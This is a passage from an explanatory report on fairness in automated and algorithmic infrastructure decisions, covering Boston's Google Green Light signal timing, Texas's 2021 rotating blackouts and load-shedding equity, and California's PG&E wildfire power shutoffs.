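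Calculating these waits takes the same formula as the Sydney estimates and requires only the timing plan, not pedestrian counts. Boston could calculate them for every recommendation and publish them at almost no cost. It could also publish how many of its changes were to offsets, how many to green time and how many to cycle length, so that outsiders could roughly estimate how many could have affected people on foot.

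Other cities have had similar conflicts with the software's objective. In Manchester, England, engineers often ignored Google's recommendations because they had deliberately timed lights to favour buses or keep commuters off residential streets. Google chose early test junctions that avoided complications such as busy pedestrian crossings, bus lanes and cycle lanes. Boston has since used Green Light in Downtown and Back Bay, where these complications are harder to avoid.

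### Equality among vehicles

Google's researchers have studied fairness, but only among vehicles. *Fine-grained Measurement of Vehicle Delay Fairness* (Buchnik, Kalvari and colleagues, 2025) uses real traffic data from more than 5,100 junctions in Rio de Janeiro, Hamburg and Seattle. Vehicles going straight on, turning or coming from a side road face different delays under the same signal plan. The study uses the Gini index to measure how unequal these delays are, and examines how the inequality varies with time of day and traffic volume.

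Buchnik and colleagues also looked at real changes to signal plans to see whether cutting delay usually spread it more equally. The study's abstract includes neither the answer nor Gini values for the three cities.

Either result is possible. Suppose 100 vehicles reach a light, half of them pass on green and the other half wait 40 seconds. The Gini index is 0.5. A better offset then lets 80 through on green, while the other 20 still wait 40 seconds. Total delay falls from 2,000 seconds to 800, yet the index rises to 0.8 because fewer vehicles share the remaining delay. Green Light could easily produce this pattern, since it tries to reduce stops. A city that required every change to lower the Gini index would reject this one, even though no driver waits longer than before.

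The index can also rise because some drivers wait longer. Suppose 90 main-road drivers wait 20 seconds each and 10 side-street drivers wait 40. Cutting the main-road wait to 15 seconds and raising the side-street wait to 60 reduces total delay by 11%, but the index rises from 0.08 to 0.21. To tell whether a rise reflects longer waits for some drivers, an auditor needs the waits for each movement before and after the change, similar to the separate figures for main and side roads that Riehl and colleagues gave for Esslingen.

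Even with those figures, the index would measure only equality among vehicles, so a bus with 40 passengers would count the same as a car with only a driver. Pedestrians and cyclists don't count, so the longer cycle near the station could lower the index while making most of the people there worse off. An index for a single junction also can't show whether the same people wait at one badly timed light after another, or whether the long waits are concentrated in poorer districts.

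The study shows that Google can compare delays among vehicles at thousands of junctions. Google could therefore add the change in delay for each movement to the reports it sends cities, so that engineers could see which drivers lost time as well as the overall effect.

### What engineers catch and miss

Boston's engineers catch two kinds of problem before a change takes effect. One is an error in the sequence of phases, which Green Light infers from vehicle movements and sometimes gets wrong, especially where many roads meet. The dashboard displays the inferred sequence, so an engineer who knows the junction can spot the error. The other is a conflict with something the model doesn't account for, such as pedestrians at a station.

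Engineers had approved the changes that the city later reversed. The effects of a new timing are hard to predict, and only measurements taken afterwards showed that these changes didn't work. Engineers can consider pedestrians before they approve a change, but Google's follow-up report covers only vehicles. If an engineer overlooks a harm to pedestrians and traffic improves, Google will still recommend keeping the change.

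Neither the 2025 announcement nor Franklin-Hodge gives the number of recommendations that engineers rejected. In 2024, the city said it assessed whether each recommendation was safe, feasible and effective, according to Universal Hub's *Boston starts using Google AI to rejigger traffic-light timing to reduce road congestion*. Those criteria don't include fairness, so considering who loses time may be left to each reviewer.

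The workload is manageable for now. Google sends a few recommendations a week, and Boston's traffic centre already makes more than 1,000 real-time signal adjustments a month. But if three recommendations a week became thirty with no extra staff time, an hour of review for each would shrink to six minutes. An engineer could still spot an impossible phase sequence in that time, but would be less likely to visit the crossing or find out why a colleague had set an unusual timing years earlier. After a long run of good recommendations, engineers would also be tempted to approve the next one without much thought.

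Some harms are hard to see in any single recommendation, however long the review takes. Three changes that each take five seconds of green from the same side street may look minor, but together they take 15. Green Light doesn't analyse whole corridors or networks, and Franklin-Hodge warns that an improvement at one junction can push queues to another with less room for them. A reviewer who looks at one junction at a time also won't notice if most of the gains go to through traffic and most of the losses to one district.

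Automating the simple checks is part of the remedy. Software could reject any proposal that breaks the crossing-time standard or raises the average wait for a Walk signal above a set limit. It could also add up the effects of successive changes on each approach. Engineers would then have more time for unusual junctions and for periodic reviews of whole corridors.

Franklin-Hodge argues that trade-offs between pedestrians and drivers reflect human values and that cities shouldn't leave them to AI. He is right, but when individual engineers make these trade-offs on their own judgement, it is hard for anyone else to check them. Boston has written down how long people get to cross a 45-foot street, and it could also write down how long they may have to wait.

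## The Texas blackouts of 2021 and fairer ways to ration power

Boston's engineers can study a signal change for weeks and undo it if it fails, but in the early hours of 15 February 2021 the operators of the Texas power grid had nine minutes to stop a fall in frequency that could have blacked out the whole network. They ordered utilities to cut customers off, and the cuts lasted nearly three days in freezing weather. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, mostly from causes connected to the outages, according to the *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, the final report of an inquiry by federal staff and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids.

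### Who and what decides

American power stations run in step at 60 cycles a second. When demand exceeds supply, they slow down, and if the frequency stays too low for too long, protective relays disconnect them to prevent damage, which worsens the shortage. That night, the grid lost 15,000 megawatts (MW) of generation in five hours, mainly because equipment froze and natural gas ran short. The frequency fell to about 59.3 cycles a second and stayed below the level that triggers the relays for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, the relays would have disconnected another 17,000 MW.

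The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit company that runs the grid for most of the state, ordered the first cut of 1,000 MW at 1:20 am. The total reached 10,000 MW by 4:30 am and 20,000 MW by 7 pm, according to *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), the preliminary findings of the federal energy regulator, FERC. The 20,000 MW total was more than a quarter of ERCOT's record winter demand.

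Machine learning played no part in these decisions:

| Step | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Order a total cut | ERCOT's control-room operators |
| Divide it among utilities | A fixed table of percentages |
| Choose which feeders to switch off | Utility staff, following plans that spare critical users |
| Cut more if the frequency keeps falling | Relays on designated feeders, automatically |

The percentages reflect each utility's share of peak demand. S&P Global (2021) lists 36.01% for Oncor in Dallas, 24.83% for CenterPoint in Houston and 3.71% for Austin Energy. At the worst point, Oncor therefore had to cut about 7,200 MW and Austin Energy about 740 MW. This method treats utilities equally, but each one decides which neighbourhoods lose power.

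### Homes that share a line with a hospital

Texas law gave priority to areas with critical facilities such as hospitals, police stations and waterworks. A utility usually can't keep the power on at a hospital while cutting it to the houses nearby, because one feeder often serves them all. The energy consultant Alison Silverstein described these households as "essentially freeloading" in Skibell and Lee (2021), *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*. She added that feeders without critical users tend to serve more low-income residents.

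Keeping hospitals and waterworks running is easy to justify, but every feeder that a utility spares shifts the cuts to others. The more homes share a hospital's feeder, the larger that shift is. If a feeder carries 10 MW and the hospital needs 2 MW, sparing the feeder also protects 8 MW of ordinary demand, which customers on other feeders have to give up instead. Silverstein proposes dividing the network into smaller circuits.

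The lists of critical users were also incomplete. FERC found that most of the gas production and processing facilities it surveyed were not protected from power cuts, so some cuts reduced the fuel supply to power stations and made the shortage worse. The size of this effect is unknown, but it didn't start the crisis. Of the gas-fired units that suffered fuel shortages, 60% had already failed or lost output by 14 February, before ERCOT cut anyone off.

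### Why the cuts stopped rotating

Utilities normally switch off one group of feeders for a short time, restore it and move to the next. This works only if they have enough feeders to take turns. If $m$ is the share of demand they must cut, $u$ the share they hold back for automatic relays and $c$ the share on protected feeders, each remaining feeder is off for this fraction of the time:

$$\frac{m}{1-u-c}.$$

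ERCOT had to reserve 25% of demand for the relays. If another 30% was on protected feeders, 45% was left to rotate. A 2% cut would then turn off each remaining feeder for about an hour a day. A 14% cut, the low end of what ERCOT ordered on 15 and 16 February, would turn each off for seven and a half hours a day, and a 28% cut, the high end, for 15 hours. If protected feeders carried 47% of demand instead of 30%, a 28% cut would keep every remaining feeder off all day.

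Utilities had to disconnect some of the feeders reserved for the relays, which left less automatic protection if the frequency fell again. Restoring a feeder after a long outage is also difficult, because heaters and other appliances all start at once and can draw far more than the feeder's normal peak. Many utilities left the same neighbourhoods without power until the crisis was over.

More imported power would have helped. ERCOT could import at most 1,220 MW, while two neighbouring grid operators together received up to 13,000 MW from the east and needed much smaller cuts. UT Austin's *Texas Winter Blackout Analysis Sheds Light on ERCOT's Summer Warnings* (2021) concludes that extra import capacity wouldn't have replaced all the lost generation, but might have left enough power to rotate the cuts. How long a household went without power therefore depended partly on decisions made years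 earlier about power lines.

### Measuring the blackout from space

The best public data count outages only by county, which can hide large differences between neighbourhoods. Researchers in e-GUIDE, a university group, looked instead for places that went dark at night. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funded them, published their first results in April 2021. About 47% of people in areas with a high minority share had lost power, compared with 10 to 11% in mainly white areas.

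*The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah and colleagues, 2023), the peer-reviewed version, reports a smaller gap of 33% against 18 to 19%. People in the areas with the highest minority share were about 1.8 times as likely to lose power, rather than more than four times. The later figures deserve more weight because they use a longer baseline and a better correction for snow, and they match the utilities' county totals more closely.

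The revised method works as follows:

1. Divide satellite images into squares about 450 metres wide and calculate each square's normal brightness from the 13 months before the storm, leaving out cloudy and moonlit nights.
2. Average the usable images from the four storm nights and correct for snow, which reflected so much light that Texas looked twice as bright as usual.
3. Calculate $z=(b-\bar b)/\sigma$, where $b$ is the brightness during the storm, $\bar b$ is the normal brightness and $\sigma$ is its usual variation.
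4. Count everyone in a square as without power if $z$ is below −1.6, the threshold that best reproduces the utilities' county totals.
5. Combine the squares into census block groups, most with fewer than 2,000 residents, and compare them with data on race and income.

For example, if a square's brightness has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a reading of 30 gives $z=-2$ and counts as a blackout, while a reading of 36 gives $z=-1.4$ and doesn't.

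Independent data mostly support the resulting map. Across 51 Austin postcodes, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the utility's numbers. In Houston, voltage sensors confirmed 89% of the areas the map marked as dark, but the map missed about 27% of the areas with outages.

The satellite passed only once a night, so it could miss a house that lost power at noon and count one that lost power for only an hour as blacked out. Clouds hid a fifth of the squares on all four nights. A neighbourhood can also go dim because people have left, and the method can't distinguish a deliberate cut from a fallen power line. Shah and colleagues found no link between their errors and a county's share of minority residents, but errors could still differ between neighbourhoods in the same county.

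Geography explains part of the racial gap. Outages were concentrated in the south and east of Texas, where more minority residents live, and a map of Harris County, which includes Houston, shows no clear pattern. But in a statistical model that compares areas within the same county, the odds of an outage still rise by about 1% for each percentage point of minority population. By that estimate, an area with an 80% minority share has about 1.8 times the odds of an area with a 20% share.

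### Other evidence on who lost power

Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, surveyed 753 households in eight Texas metropolitan areas by telephone. After adjustment for income, housing and other factors, Black households had been without power for an average of 58.6 hours, compared with 34.8 for white households. Families with children also had longer outages. The size of the racial gap is uncertain because the survey took place five months after the storm and included only 81 Black households. But unlike the satellite study, the survey measured how long individual households were without power.

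In *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) used very low population activity as a proxy for power outages in Harris County. The 106 hardest-hit of its 786 census tracts were poorer and had larger Black and Hispanic populations. This proxy is less reliable than meter readings because activity also falls when residents leave or stay indoors.

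The most direct figures come from Austin Energy's records for the morning of 16 February, which Skibell and Lee obtained. In two historically Black and Latino postcodes in East Austin, 62 to 77% of customers had no power, compared with 8% downtown. But 89 to 100% of customers in some wealthy suburbs also had no power, and the data show no significant link between outages and income across the city.

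| Evidence | Difference by race | Difference by income |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, statewide | 33% without power in high-minority areas, 18–19% in mainly white areas | 22–24% without power at every income level |
| Grineski and colleagues, eight metropolitan areas | 58.6 hours for Black households, 34.8 for white | No significant difference |
| Lee and colleagues, Harris County | Median Black share of 20% in the hardest-hit tracts, 12% in the county | Median income of $40,853 in the hardest-hit tracts, $56,429 in the county |
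| Skibell and Lee, Austin | 62–77% without power in two East Austin postcodes, 8% downtown | No significant correlation |

The racial disparity is fairly well established, because researchers using different methods have found it in different places. Its size and the role of income are much less certain. Shah and colleagues found that the risk rose with income in their statistical models, especially where many minority residents lived.

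A power cut can also do more harm to a poor household than to a rich one, even if both lose power for the same length of time. Richer households can more easily afford a generator or a hotel, and poorer ones often live in badly insulated homes that cool quickly.

### Unequal outcomes without proof of intent

None of these studies shows that anyone chose feeders by race. In UMass Amherst's *Frozen Out*, Jay Taneja, who leads the e-GUIDE group, acknowledged that the satellite analysis "does not tell us why differences in blackouts arise". Possible causes include storm damage, older equipment, the location of failed power stations and the utilities' choice of feeders.

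Protecting critical facilities could produce a racial gap in blackouts without any racial motive. In poor and middle-income parts of Texas, mainly white areas had more than four times as many critical facilities per person as areas with a high share of minority residents, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. East Austin's city council member blamed the area's shortage on a history of segregation, which the city formalised in a 1928 plan.

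However, this explains at most part of the gap. Shah and colleagues found that having a critical facility reduced a block group's odds of losing power by just 16%. The true effect of sharing a feeder with a hospital may be larger, because feeders don't follow census boundaries. A hospital's feeder can keep the power on for homes in the next block group while others close to the hospital lose power.

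Oncor's chief executive told state lawmakers that he had ordered his staff to manage the outages even-handedly, and that the outages fell about equally on Dallas's historically Black south and historically white north. But Oncor had no breakdown by postcode to support this, and the utilities in Houston and San Antonio declined to release neighbourhood figures. In E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*, an Oncor spokesperson said that technical factors determined where power was cut and denied that wealthy neighbourhoods had escaped the cuts.

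An auditor could test these explanations with three records from each utility: when it switched each feeder off and on, which feeders it protected and why, and which lines the storm had broken. Comparing unprotected, undamaged feeders would show whether neighbourhoods with different populations fared differently under the same conditions. The auditor could separately check whether the list of protected feeders was justified.

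### What Texas law requires

In 2021, Texas's rules divided power cuts among utilities and protected critical users, but set no standard for fairness between neighbourhoods. A utility could meet its obligation by leaving the same families without power for three days.

The legislature responded later that year with Senate Bill 3. It required the state regulator to divide future cuts among utilities according to their seasonal peak demand and to define which types of critical user get priority. Utilities also have to explain their load-shedding procedures to customers, and gas facilities can qualify as critical. These changes are useful, especially the protection for gas facilities. But the law doesn't limit how long customers can go without power or how much outages can differ between neighbourhoods.

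A better rule could simply be that no unprotected feeder stays off for more than four hours while another that could take its place has not been cut. An outsider could check compliance from the switching records. The NERC report recommends a smaller step, that utilities consider telling customers about protected feeders so that people without power understand why the lights are on nearby.

### Spreading the cuts by calculation

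*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* shows how to write fairness between places into the calculation. Let $s_i$ be the power cut at point $i$ on the network, $d_i$ the demand there and $r_i=s_i/d_i$ the share cut. The software minimises

$$\sum_g f(P_g)+C\sum_i s_i,$$

where $f(P_g)$ is the cost of running generator $g$ and $C$ is a penalty for each unit of demand cut. The solution must respect the physical limits of the lines and generators, and also satisfy

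$$G=\frac{\sum_{i,j}|r_i-r_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar r}\le\beta.$$

Here $n$ is the number of points, $\bar r$ is the average share cut and $G$ is a version of the Gini index. Fairness is a limit on the solution rather than a term in the objective, and the operator uses $\beta$ to set how strict it is. If one of two places loses 10% of its demand and the other loses 30%, $G=0.5$. A limit of 0.05 would allow the larger share to exceed the smaller by only about 11%, so if one place lost 20%, the other could lose about 22%.

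The test used a standard 14-point model network with its demand doubled to 518 MW. When the largest generator failed, only 440 MW of capacity remained. With a loose fairness limit, the software concentrated the cuts on three points and cut almost all the power at one of them, because serving distant points wastes more power in the lines. Tightening $\beta$ from 1 to 0.05 spread the cuts across most of the network. Total cost rose by 1.27%, and the software cut an extra 1.03 MW.

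This is a small sacrifice, but the test makes fairness look easier to achieve than it would be in Texas. The model can cut any fraction of demand at a point, whereas a feeder is either on or off. The model also gives no special protection to a point with a hospital.

A more serious problem is that the criterion doesn't control who loses power within each place, or for how long. Suppose a city has ten equal feeders and must cut 30% of its demand. It could leave the same three off for three days and still report the same 30% cut as a neighbouring city that rotates the cuts among its feeders. The index would be 0 between the cities but 0.78 among the first city's feeders. ERCOT's fixed percentages have the same weakness. A fairer calculation would add up the hours each feeder has already been off and count them when choosing the next cut.

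### Limiting every home instead of darkening some

Smart meters make it possible to ration power by individual home instead of by feeder. Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms to manage load shedding events in developing countries*, had already proposed considering fairness among homes. A newer idea is to let every home keep some electricity, perhaps enough for lights, a phone and a refrigerator, but not an oven.

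Reguant and Wagner (2026), in *Smart Power Limits*, a working paper from Northwestern University, compare this with a random blackout. A blackout cuts off a share $\alpha$ of homes completely. Under a power limit, the utility selects a share $\beta$ of homes at random and holds each to at most $\kappa$, so a home that wants $x$ gets $\min(x,\kappa)$. The two save the same amount of electricity when

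$$\beta\,E[\max(x-\kappa,0)]=\alpha\,E[x],$$

where $E$ means the average over homes. Only selected homes that want more than $\kappa$ notice the limit. They are fewer than the homes a blackout would darken if the average excess above the limit, among homes that exceed it, is larger than the average home's whole consumption.

This happens when a few homes use a lot. If eight homes each use 0.2 kilowatts (kW) and two each use 1.7 kW, the total is 5 kW. A limit of 0.7 kW per home saves 2 kW and affects only the two heavy users. A random blackout would have to cut power to four of the ten homes, on average, to save as much.

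Reguant and Wagner tested the idea on hourly meter data from nearly 1.3 million Spanish households between January 2016 and April 2017. They simulated limits that would save as much electricity as blacking out 5% of homes. With a strict limit of 0.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per hour, the utility had to select two homes for each home that a blackout would have cut off. With a generous limit of 1.5 kWh, it had to select about nine, but on average far fewer than one of those nine reached the limit.

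The generous limit can't handle a severe shortage, however. Even if it applied to every home, it would cut household demand by only about 13%, and at its worst the Texas order was 28% of peak demand from all users. The stricter limit could cut household demand by about half, since limiting two homes replaces one blackout. But it would rule out electric heating, which many people would need most in a freeze. In the Spanish data, homes with electric heating but no cooling used an average of 0.68 kWh an hour, compared with 0.25 in homes with neither.

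A household's preference for a limit over a blackout depends on how much worse the blackout would be. A heavy user is twice as likely to be selected for the strict limit as for a blackout, so it gains only if being held to 0.25 kWh is less than half as bad as having no power. That is plausible for someone who needs a medical device or a working phone. The generous limit would have to be less than about a ninth as bad as a blackout. Max-min fairness also favours a limit, because nobody is left without power.

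Which households are affected most also depends on how the limit is set. Spanish households pay for a maximum power level, and Reguant and Wagner also tested limits set as a percentage of that level. The poorest fifth of households contracted for 3.47 kW on average and the richest fifth for 4.91 kW, although the richest fifth used only about 12% more electricity. At 15% of contracted power, the poorest fifth would get 0.52 kW and the richest fifth 0.74 kW. The percentage limit affected poorer households more, while the same limit for everyone generally affected richer households more.

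These results by income need some caution because the income estimates come partly from patterns of electricity use and contracted power. Electric heating can also reverse poorer homes' advantage when the uniform limit is high, particularly around Madrid, where more low-income households heat with electricity.

If a home exceeds its limit for long enough, the breaker trips and the power stays off until someone reduces the load and reconnects. An empty house could remain without power, as could one whose occupant is too ill to reach the breaker. The hourly data miss short surges, such as a refrigerator starting up, although the meters tolerate brief ones.

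France piloted power limits with 115,000 customers in 2024, and South Africa's state utility has run trials with similar meters. Reguant and Wagner mention both but give no results for fairness. In Texas in 2021, the meters' control system could process only a couple of thousand shut-off requests a day, according to the grid researcher Joshua Rhodes, when the crisis would have required millions.

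### Data centres and Senate Bill 6

Cutting power to very large users is much simpler than controlling it in millions of homes. A data centre can have its own connection to the high-voltage network, so switching it off doesn't cut power to its neighbours. In February 2021, a cut of 20,000 MW left more than four million customers without power, or roughly 5 kW each. At that rate, a 75 MW data centre uses as much electricity as 15,000 customers.

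Texas adopted this approach in Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025. Its main terms for emergencies apply to sites with a demand of 75 MW or more:

- **Disconnection:** Sites that connect after 31 December 2025 need equipment and procedures that allow the utility to cut their supply during load shedding. Critical industrial users and critical gas facilities are exempt.
- **Backup power:** In an emergency, ERCOT can have utilities tell large users to run their own backup generators or reduce demand.
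- **Paid reductions:** ERCOT has to set up a service that pays large users to reduce demand when it expects an emergency.

The disconnection rule doesn't cover data centres that were already connected, so by December 2026 it had applied to less than a year of new connections. Even where a utility has the equipment to disconnect a data centre, it may still cut homes first. If the aim is to protect households, the order of cuts needs to be explicit.

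Switching off data centres also helps households less than it first appears. If Texas is short of 20,000 MW and then adds 5,000 MW of data centres without any new power stations, the shortage grows to 25,000 MW, and switching off the data centres only brings it back to 20,000 MW. Households gain if the data centres also bring new generation that keeps working in the cold, because homes can use that power when the data centres switch off.

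Abruptly cutting power to every data centre could do harm far from the sites, because some run services for hospitals, emergency calls or the grid itself. But many can use backup generators or move work elsewhere, while a family in an unheated flat has fewer options. A utility could protect the essential services and still cut the rest if operators had to identify those services before an emergency and couldn't claim a whole site as critical because a small part of it is.

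## California's wildfire power shutoffs

California's utilities sometimes turn off power lines at risk before dangerous weather arrives, because high wind can push branches into a live line or bring the line down, and the sparks can start a wildfire. These public safety power shutoffs can happen even when the utilities have plenty of electricity, unlike the 2021 power cuts in Texas, which resulted from a shortage.

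*De-energization as maladaptation* (Burrows, McConnell and colleagues, 2025) reports that shutoffs began in California in the early 2010s and became common after the 2018 Camp Fire. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), whose equipment started that fire, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter and lost about $30 billion from the 2017 and 2018 fire seasons. A shutoff protects the public from fire and the company from liability, but customers bear most of the harm from the outage. PG&E therefore has a financial reason to cut power too readily, which makes outside checks important.

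### From forecast to shutoff

PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) describes how the company decided to cut off 5,186 customers in eight counties on 15 July 2026. For local distribution lines, the main steps are as follows:

1. PG&E forecasts the weather several days ahead for hexagons of 0.7 square kilometres. It considers a shutoff only where conditions are windy and dry, with sustained winds above 19 mph, humidity below 30% and little moisture in the vegetation.
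2. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that the weather will cause an outage, using factors such as wind speed, tree height and the age of the poles. It learned from more than 650,000 outages since 2008.
3. A second model estimates the probability that such an outage would start a fire. PG&E multiplies the two, and combines the result with the probability that a fire would become catastrophic.
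4. Technosylva, a wildfire-modelling company, runs more than 100 million simulations a day of how fires would spread.
5. PG&E lists a place for shutoff if the combined score exceeds 6, or if simulated fires spread faster than 0.375 mph with flames over 10 feet. Urgent problems with trees or equipment that crews haven't fixed can also put it on the list.
6. Staff work out which circuits serve the listed places, and look for ways to keep customers connected, such as rerouting power or supplying generators.
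7. In the last 12 hours, meteorologists switch from forecasts to live observations. The lead meteorologist advises a company officer, who makes the decision.

Suppose the chance of an outage is 2%, the chance that it starts a fire is 1% and the chance that the fire becomes catastrophic is 30%. The combined probability is $0.02\times0.01\times0.3$, or about 1 in 17,000. A product of probabilities can't exceed 1, so the threshold of 6 must be on some other scale, which is missing from PG&E's flowchart.

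People at PG&E set the thresholds for the probabilities that machine learning produces. They used 31 years of climate data and studied how different thresholds would change the number of shutoffs and customers affected. The thresholds therefore reflect a judgement about how much disruption is acceptable for a given reduction in fire risk.

A separate state office, Energy Safety, reviews PG&E's longer-term plans. In February 2026 it approved the company's wildfire plan for 2026–2028 after a 30-day public comment period (Energy Safety, 2026). The plan includes using machine-learning models to find equipment that needs repair and clearing vegetation around poles a second time each year. If this work makes lines less likely to fail, it should reduce the need for shutoffs.

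### Weighing the outage against the fire

Before the officer decides, PG&E's Risk-Benefit Tool divides the estimated harm from a wildfire by the estimated harm from the shutoff. A ratio above one supports cutting the power. In July 2026, all 24 distribution circuits under consideration had a ratio above one, but PG&E switched off only 16.

The tool counts deaths and destroyed buildings from wildfires, and deaths, customer-minutes without power and financial losses from shutoffs. It estimates deaths from a shutoff using a fixed rate per million customer-minutes, based on earlier shutoffs and other large outages, including New York's 2003 blackout and those caused by Hurricane Irma. That rate may be inaccurate for a rural district with many older residents.

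The tool gives extra weight to customers at greater risk, such as those who rely on medical equipment, but in the formulas PG&E lists, this weight multiplies only minutes without power and financial losses, not estimated deaths. The listed inputs for outage harm also omit temperature, so an hour without air conditioning at 40°C counts the same as an hour on a mild day.

The ratio makes circuits with few customers more likely to be shut off. Suppose a shutoff would prevent 100 points of expected fire harm on each of two circuits, and an outage causes 0.1 points of harm per customer. A circuit with 2,000 customers scores 0.5 and fails the test, while one with 50 customers scores 20. This keeps total harm low, but households in a remote valley could lose power repeatedly. Neither the thresholds nor the tool's listed inputs account for how often a place has already been cut off.

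The tool's result isn't binding. The lead meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below one, because an eight-hour fire simulation can greatly understate the damage from a fire that burns for days. That is a sound technical reason, but it means a ratio below one doesn't guarantee that the power stays on.

### The commission's rules

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, wrote the rules for shutoffs in a resolution and a series of decisions. They have four main parts:

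- **Notice:** Utilities should warn emergency services, local governments and critical facilities 48 to 72 hours ahead. They should warn all affected customers 24 to 48 hours ahead and again one to four hours ahead, then tell them when the power goes off and when it returns.
- **Help:** Utilities have to run centres where people can charge devices, and report on their aid for people with medical or other access needs. PG&E's aid includes portable batteries and hotel vouchers.
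- **Justification:** The utility must show that the shutoff was a last resort, explain the alternatives it considered and quantify the harm to the public.
- **Reporting:** After each event, the utility files a public report, which a company officer verifies. Anyone can comment on it.

These rules give the utility a lot of discretion. PG&E chooses the models and thresholds, and the notice periods apply only "whenever possible". The alternatives section of its July report says that tree-trimming and changes to equipment settings wouldn't have reduced the risk enough, but gives no figures to support this.

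A California programme focused on disadvantaged and vulnerable communities funds microgrids, small local networks that can keep running when the main grid is off. None of the projects it funded was operating by February 2026, according to PG&E's *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026).

### From 2019 to 2026

More than 2.7 million Californians lost power in shutoffs in October 2019, The Counter reported. On 29 October, PG&E began a shutoff affecting about 597,000 customers. About 400,000 of them were still without power from a shutoff that had started three days earlier, according to a company statement republished by News Quantified.

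PG&E's website was down or malfunctioning for most of the shutoff period, and its outage maps were inaccurate. According to CBS News, the company also gave no warning to about 50,000 customers, as well as 1,100 in its Medical Baseline programme, which serves people who need electricity for medical reasons. Emergency agencies couldn't reach the secure data they needed.

The penalty was $106 million, but the CPUC subtracted $86 million that PG&E had already credited to customers' bills on the governor's orders (CPUC, 2021). Shareholders paid the remaining $20 million through more bill credits and a contribution to a battery programme. Commission staff recommended a fine of $57,220 for later failures in reporting and notification, partly because PG&E had been forthcoming, according to a later CPUC document.

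The July 2026 shutoff was less than 1% the size of the one on 29 October 2019. Milder or more localised weather may explain much of the difference, but better engineering also helped. PG&E estimates that it kept the power on for 22,784 customers who would otherwise have lost it. It restored power to everyone affected within 24 hours of declaring the weather safe.

Warnings have improved too, but PG&E's count of notification failures leaves out some missed warnings. Sixteen of the 5,186 customers got no warning because PG&E had no valid contact details for them. Another 62 people learned late that their shutoff had been canceled. The company also sent no 48-hour notice to 89 public agencies and 180 critical facilities, because the forecast worsened too late. PG&E excludes the cases caused by missing contact details or the late forecast, since the rules allow for circumstances outside its control.

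PG&E reports that it successfully contacted all 288 Medical Baseline customers in the area it considered cutting off. But it counts a notice left on the door as a success, even if nobody has confirmed seeing it and the customer may depend on a ventilator.

Small shutoffs can still hit the same people repeatedly. PG&E carried out three in January 2025, on 13–15, 20–21 and 22–24 January. According to corrected figures, the second cut off 582 customers, while special measures kept the power on for another 477. The third cut off 579, and special measures kept the power on for 480. Each shutoff's total is 1,059, which strongly suggests that the two covered the same area.

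### Who loses power

Ptak and colleagues, cited by Burrows and colleagues, found that households in poverty were significantly less likely to lose power in the 2019 shutoffs. This differs from the usual pattern, in which poorer communities are more exposed to hazards. The Hispanic share of the population was also 18.3% lower in the shutoff zones, but older adults were consistently more affected.

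A plausible explanation is that the fire-prone hills where shutoffs are common have older and less Hispanic populations than California's cities. Poor households in those hills can still lose power despite the lower average risk. About 480,000 people in poverty lived in census tracts affected by the October 2019 shutoffs, but many kept their power because the tracts extended well beyond the shutoff zones.

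Burrows and colleagues examined shutoffs between October 2021 and September 2024 that coincided with temperatures of at least 32°C, and in some cases above 40°C. These shutoffs affected a fairly small proportion of all customers cut off, but were concentrated in areas with more older adults and mobile-home residents, who may be especially vulnerable to heat.

There is also evidence that the shutoffs harm health. Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization*, studied emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions in California from 2013 to 2019. They compared each patient's day of treatment with the same weekday in other weeks of that month, so that fixed differences between people couldn't affect the result. When a shutoff hit more than 593 customers in a postcode, the odds of a respiratory visit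 that day were 6% higher (95% confidence interval 2 to 11%). The increase was larger for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Many people with the disease use oxygen machines whose batteries often last only three or four hours, while the median shutoff lasted 86 hours.

Shutoffs had no clear effect on heart or psychiatric visits. The study can't show how many respiratory visits the shutoffs prevented by stopping fires and smoke, so it doesn't establish that they do more harm than good. It does show that the harm is large enough to consider when deciding whether to shut off power.

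### Taking earlier shutoffs into account

PG&E judges each place mainly by its own risk. But when switching off any of several sets of lines would reduce fire risk by about the same amount, a utility can choose which communities lose power. In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) propose making that choice each day using a record of which communities have already lost power.

The software first ignores fairness and minimises

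$$\alpha\,\frac{\sum_n s_n}{D}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\sum_\ell r_\ell z_\ell}{R}.$$

Here $s_n$ is the energy cut at point $n$ on the network, $D$ is total demand, $r_\ell$ is the fire risk from line $\ell$, and $R$ is the risk with every line on. The variable $z_\ell$ is 1 if line $\ell$ stays on and 0 if it is off, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between outages and fire risk.

The software then solves the problem again, allowing at most 5% more fire risk than the first solution. In the most successful version, it minimises

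$$\beta\,\frac{\sum_n s_n}{D}+(1-\beta)\,\frac{\sum_n S_n s_n}{\sum_n S_n d_n},$$

where $d_n$ is the demand at each point, $S_n$ is the energy it has already lost and $\beta$ sets how much total losses count against fairness. Older losses fade by 10% a day. A place that lost 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) yesterday and 50 the day before has $S_n=100+0.9\times50=145$. Cutting it again costs more in the calculation than cutting a place with no recent losses.

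Kody and colleagues tested this on a model transmission network with 73 connection points and 120 lines, placed on a map of southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada. They used real fire forecasts and demand patterns for ten days in June 2021. With $\beta=0.75$, the method spread the outages more evenly, but with an additional 1% of energy lost and 0.3% more fire risk.

Another version minimised the gap between the places that had lost the most and the least energy. With $\beta=0.25$, it made losses nearly equal but increased the total loss by 30%, apparently because the software cut power unnecessarily in places that had been doing well. Using the Gini index as a target carries the same risk.

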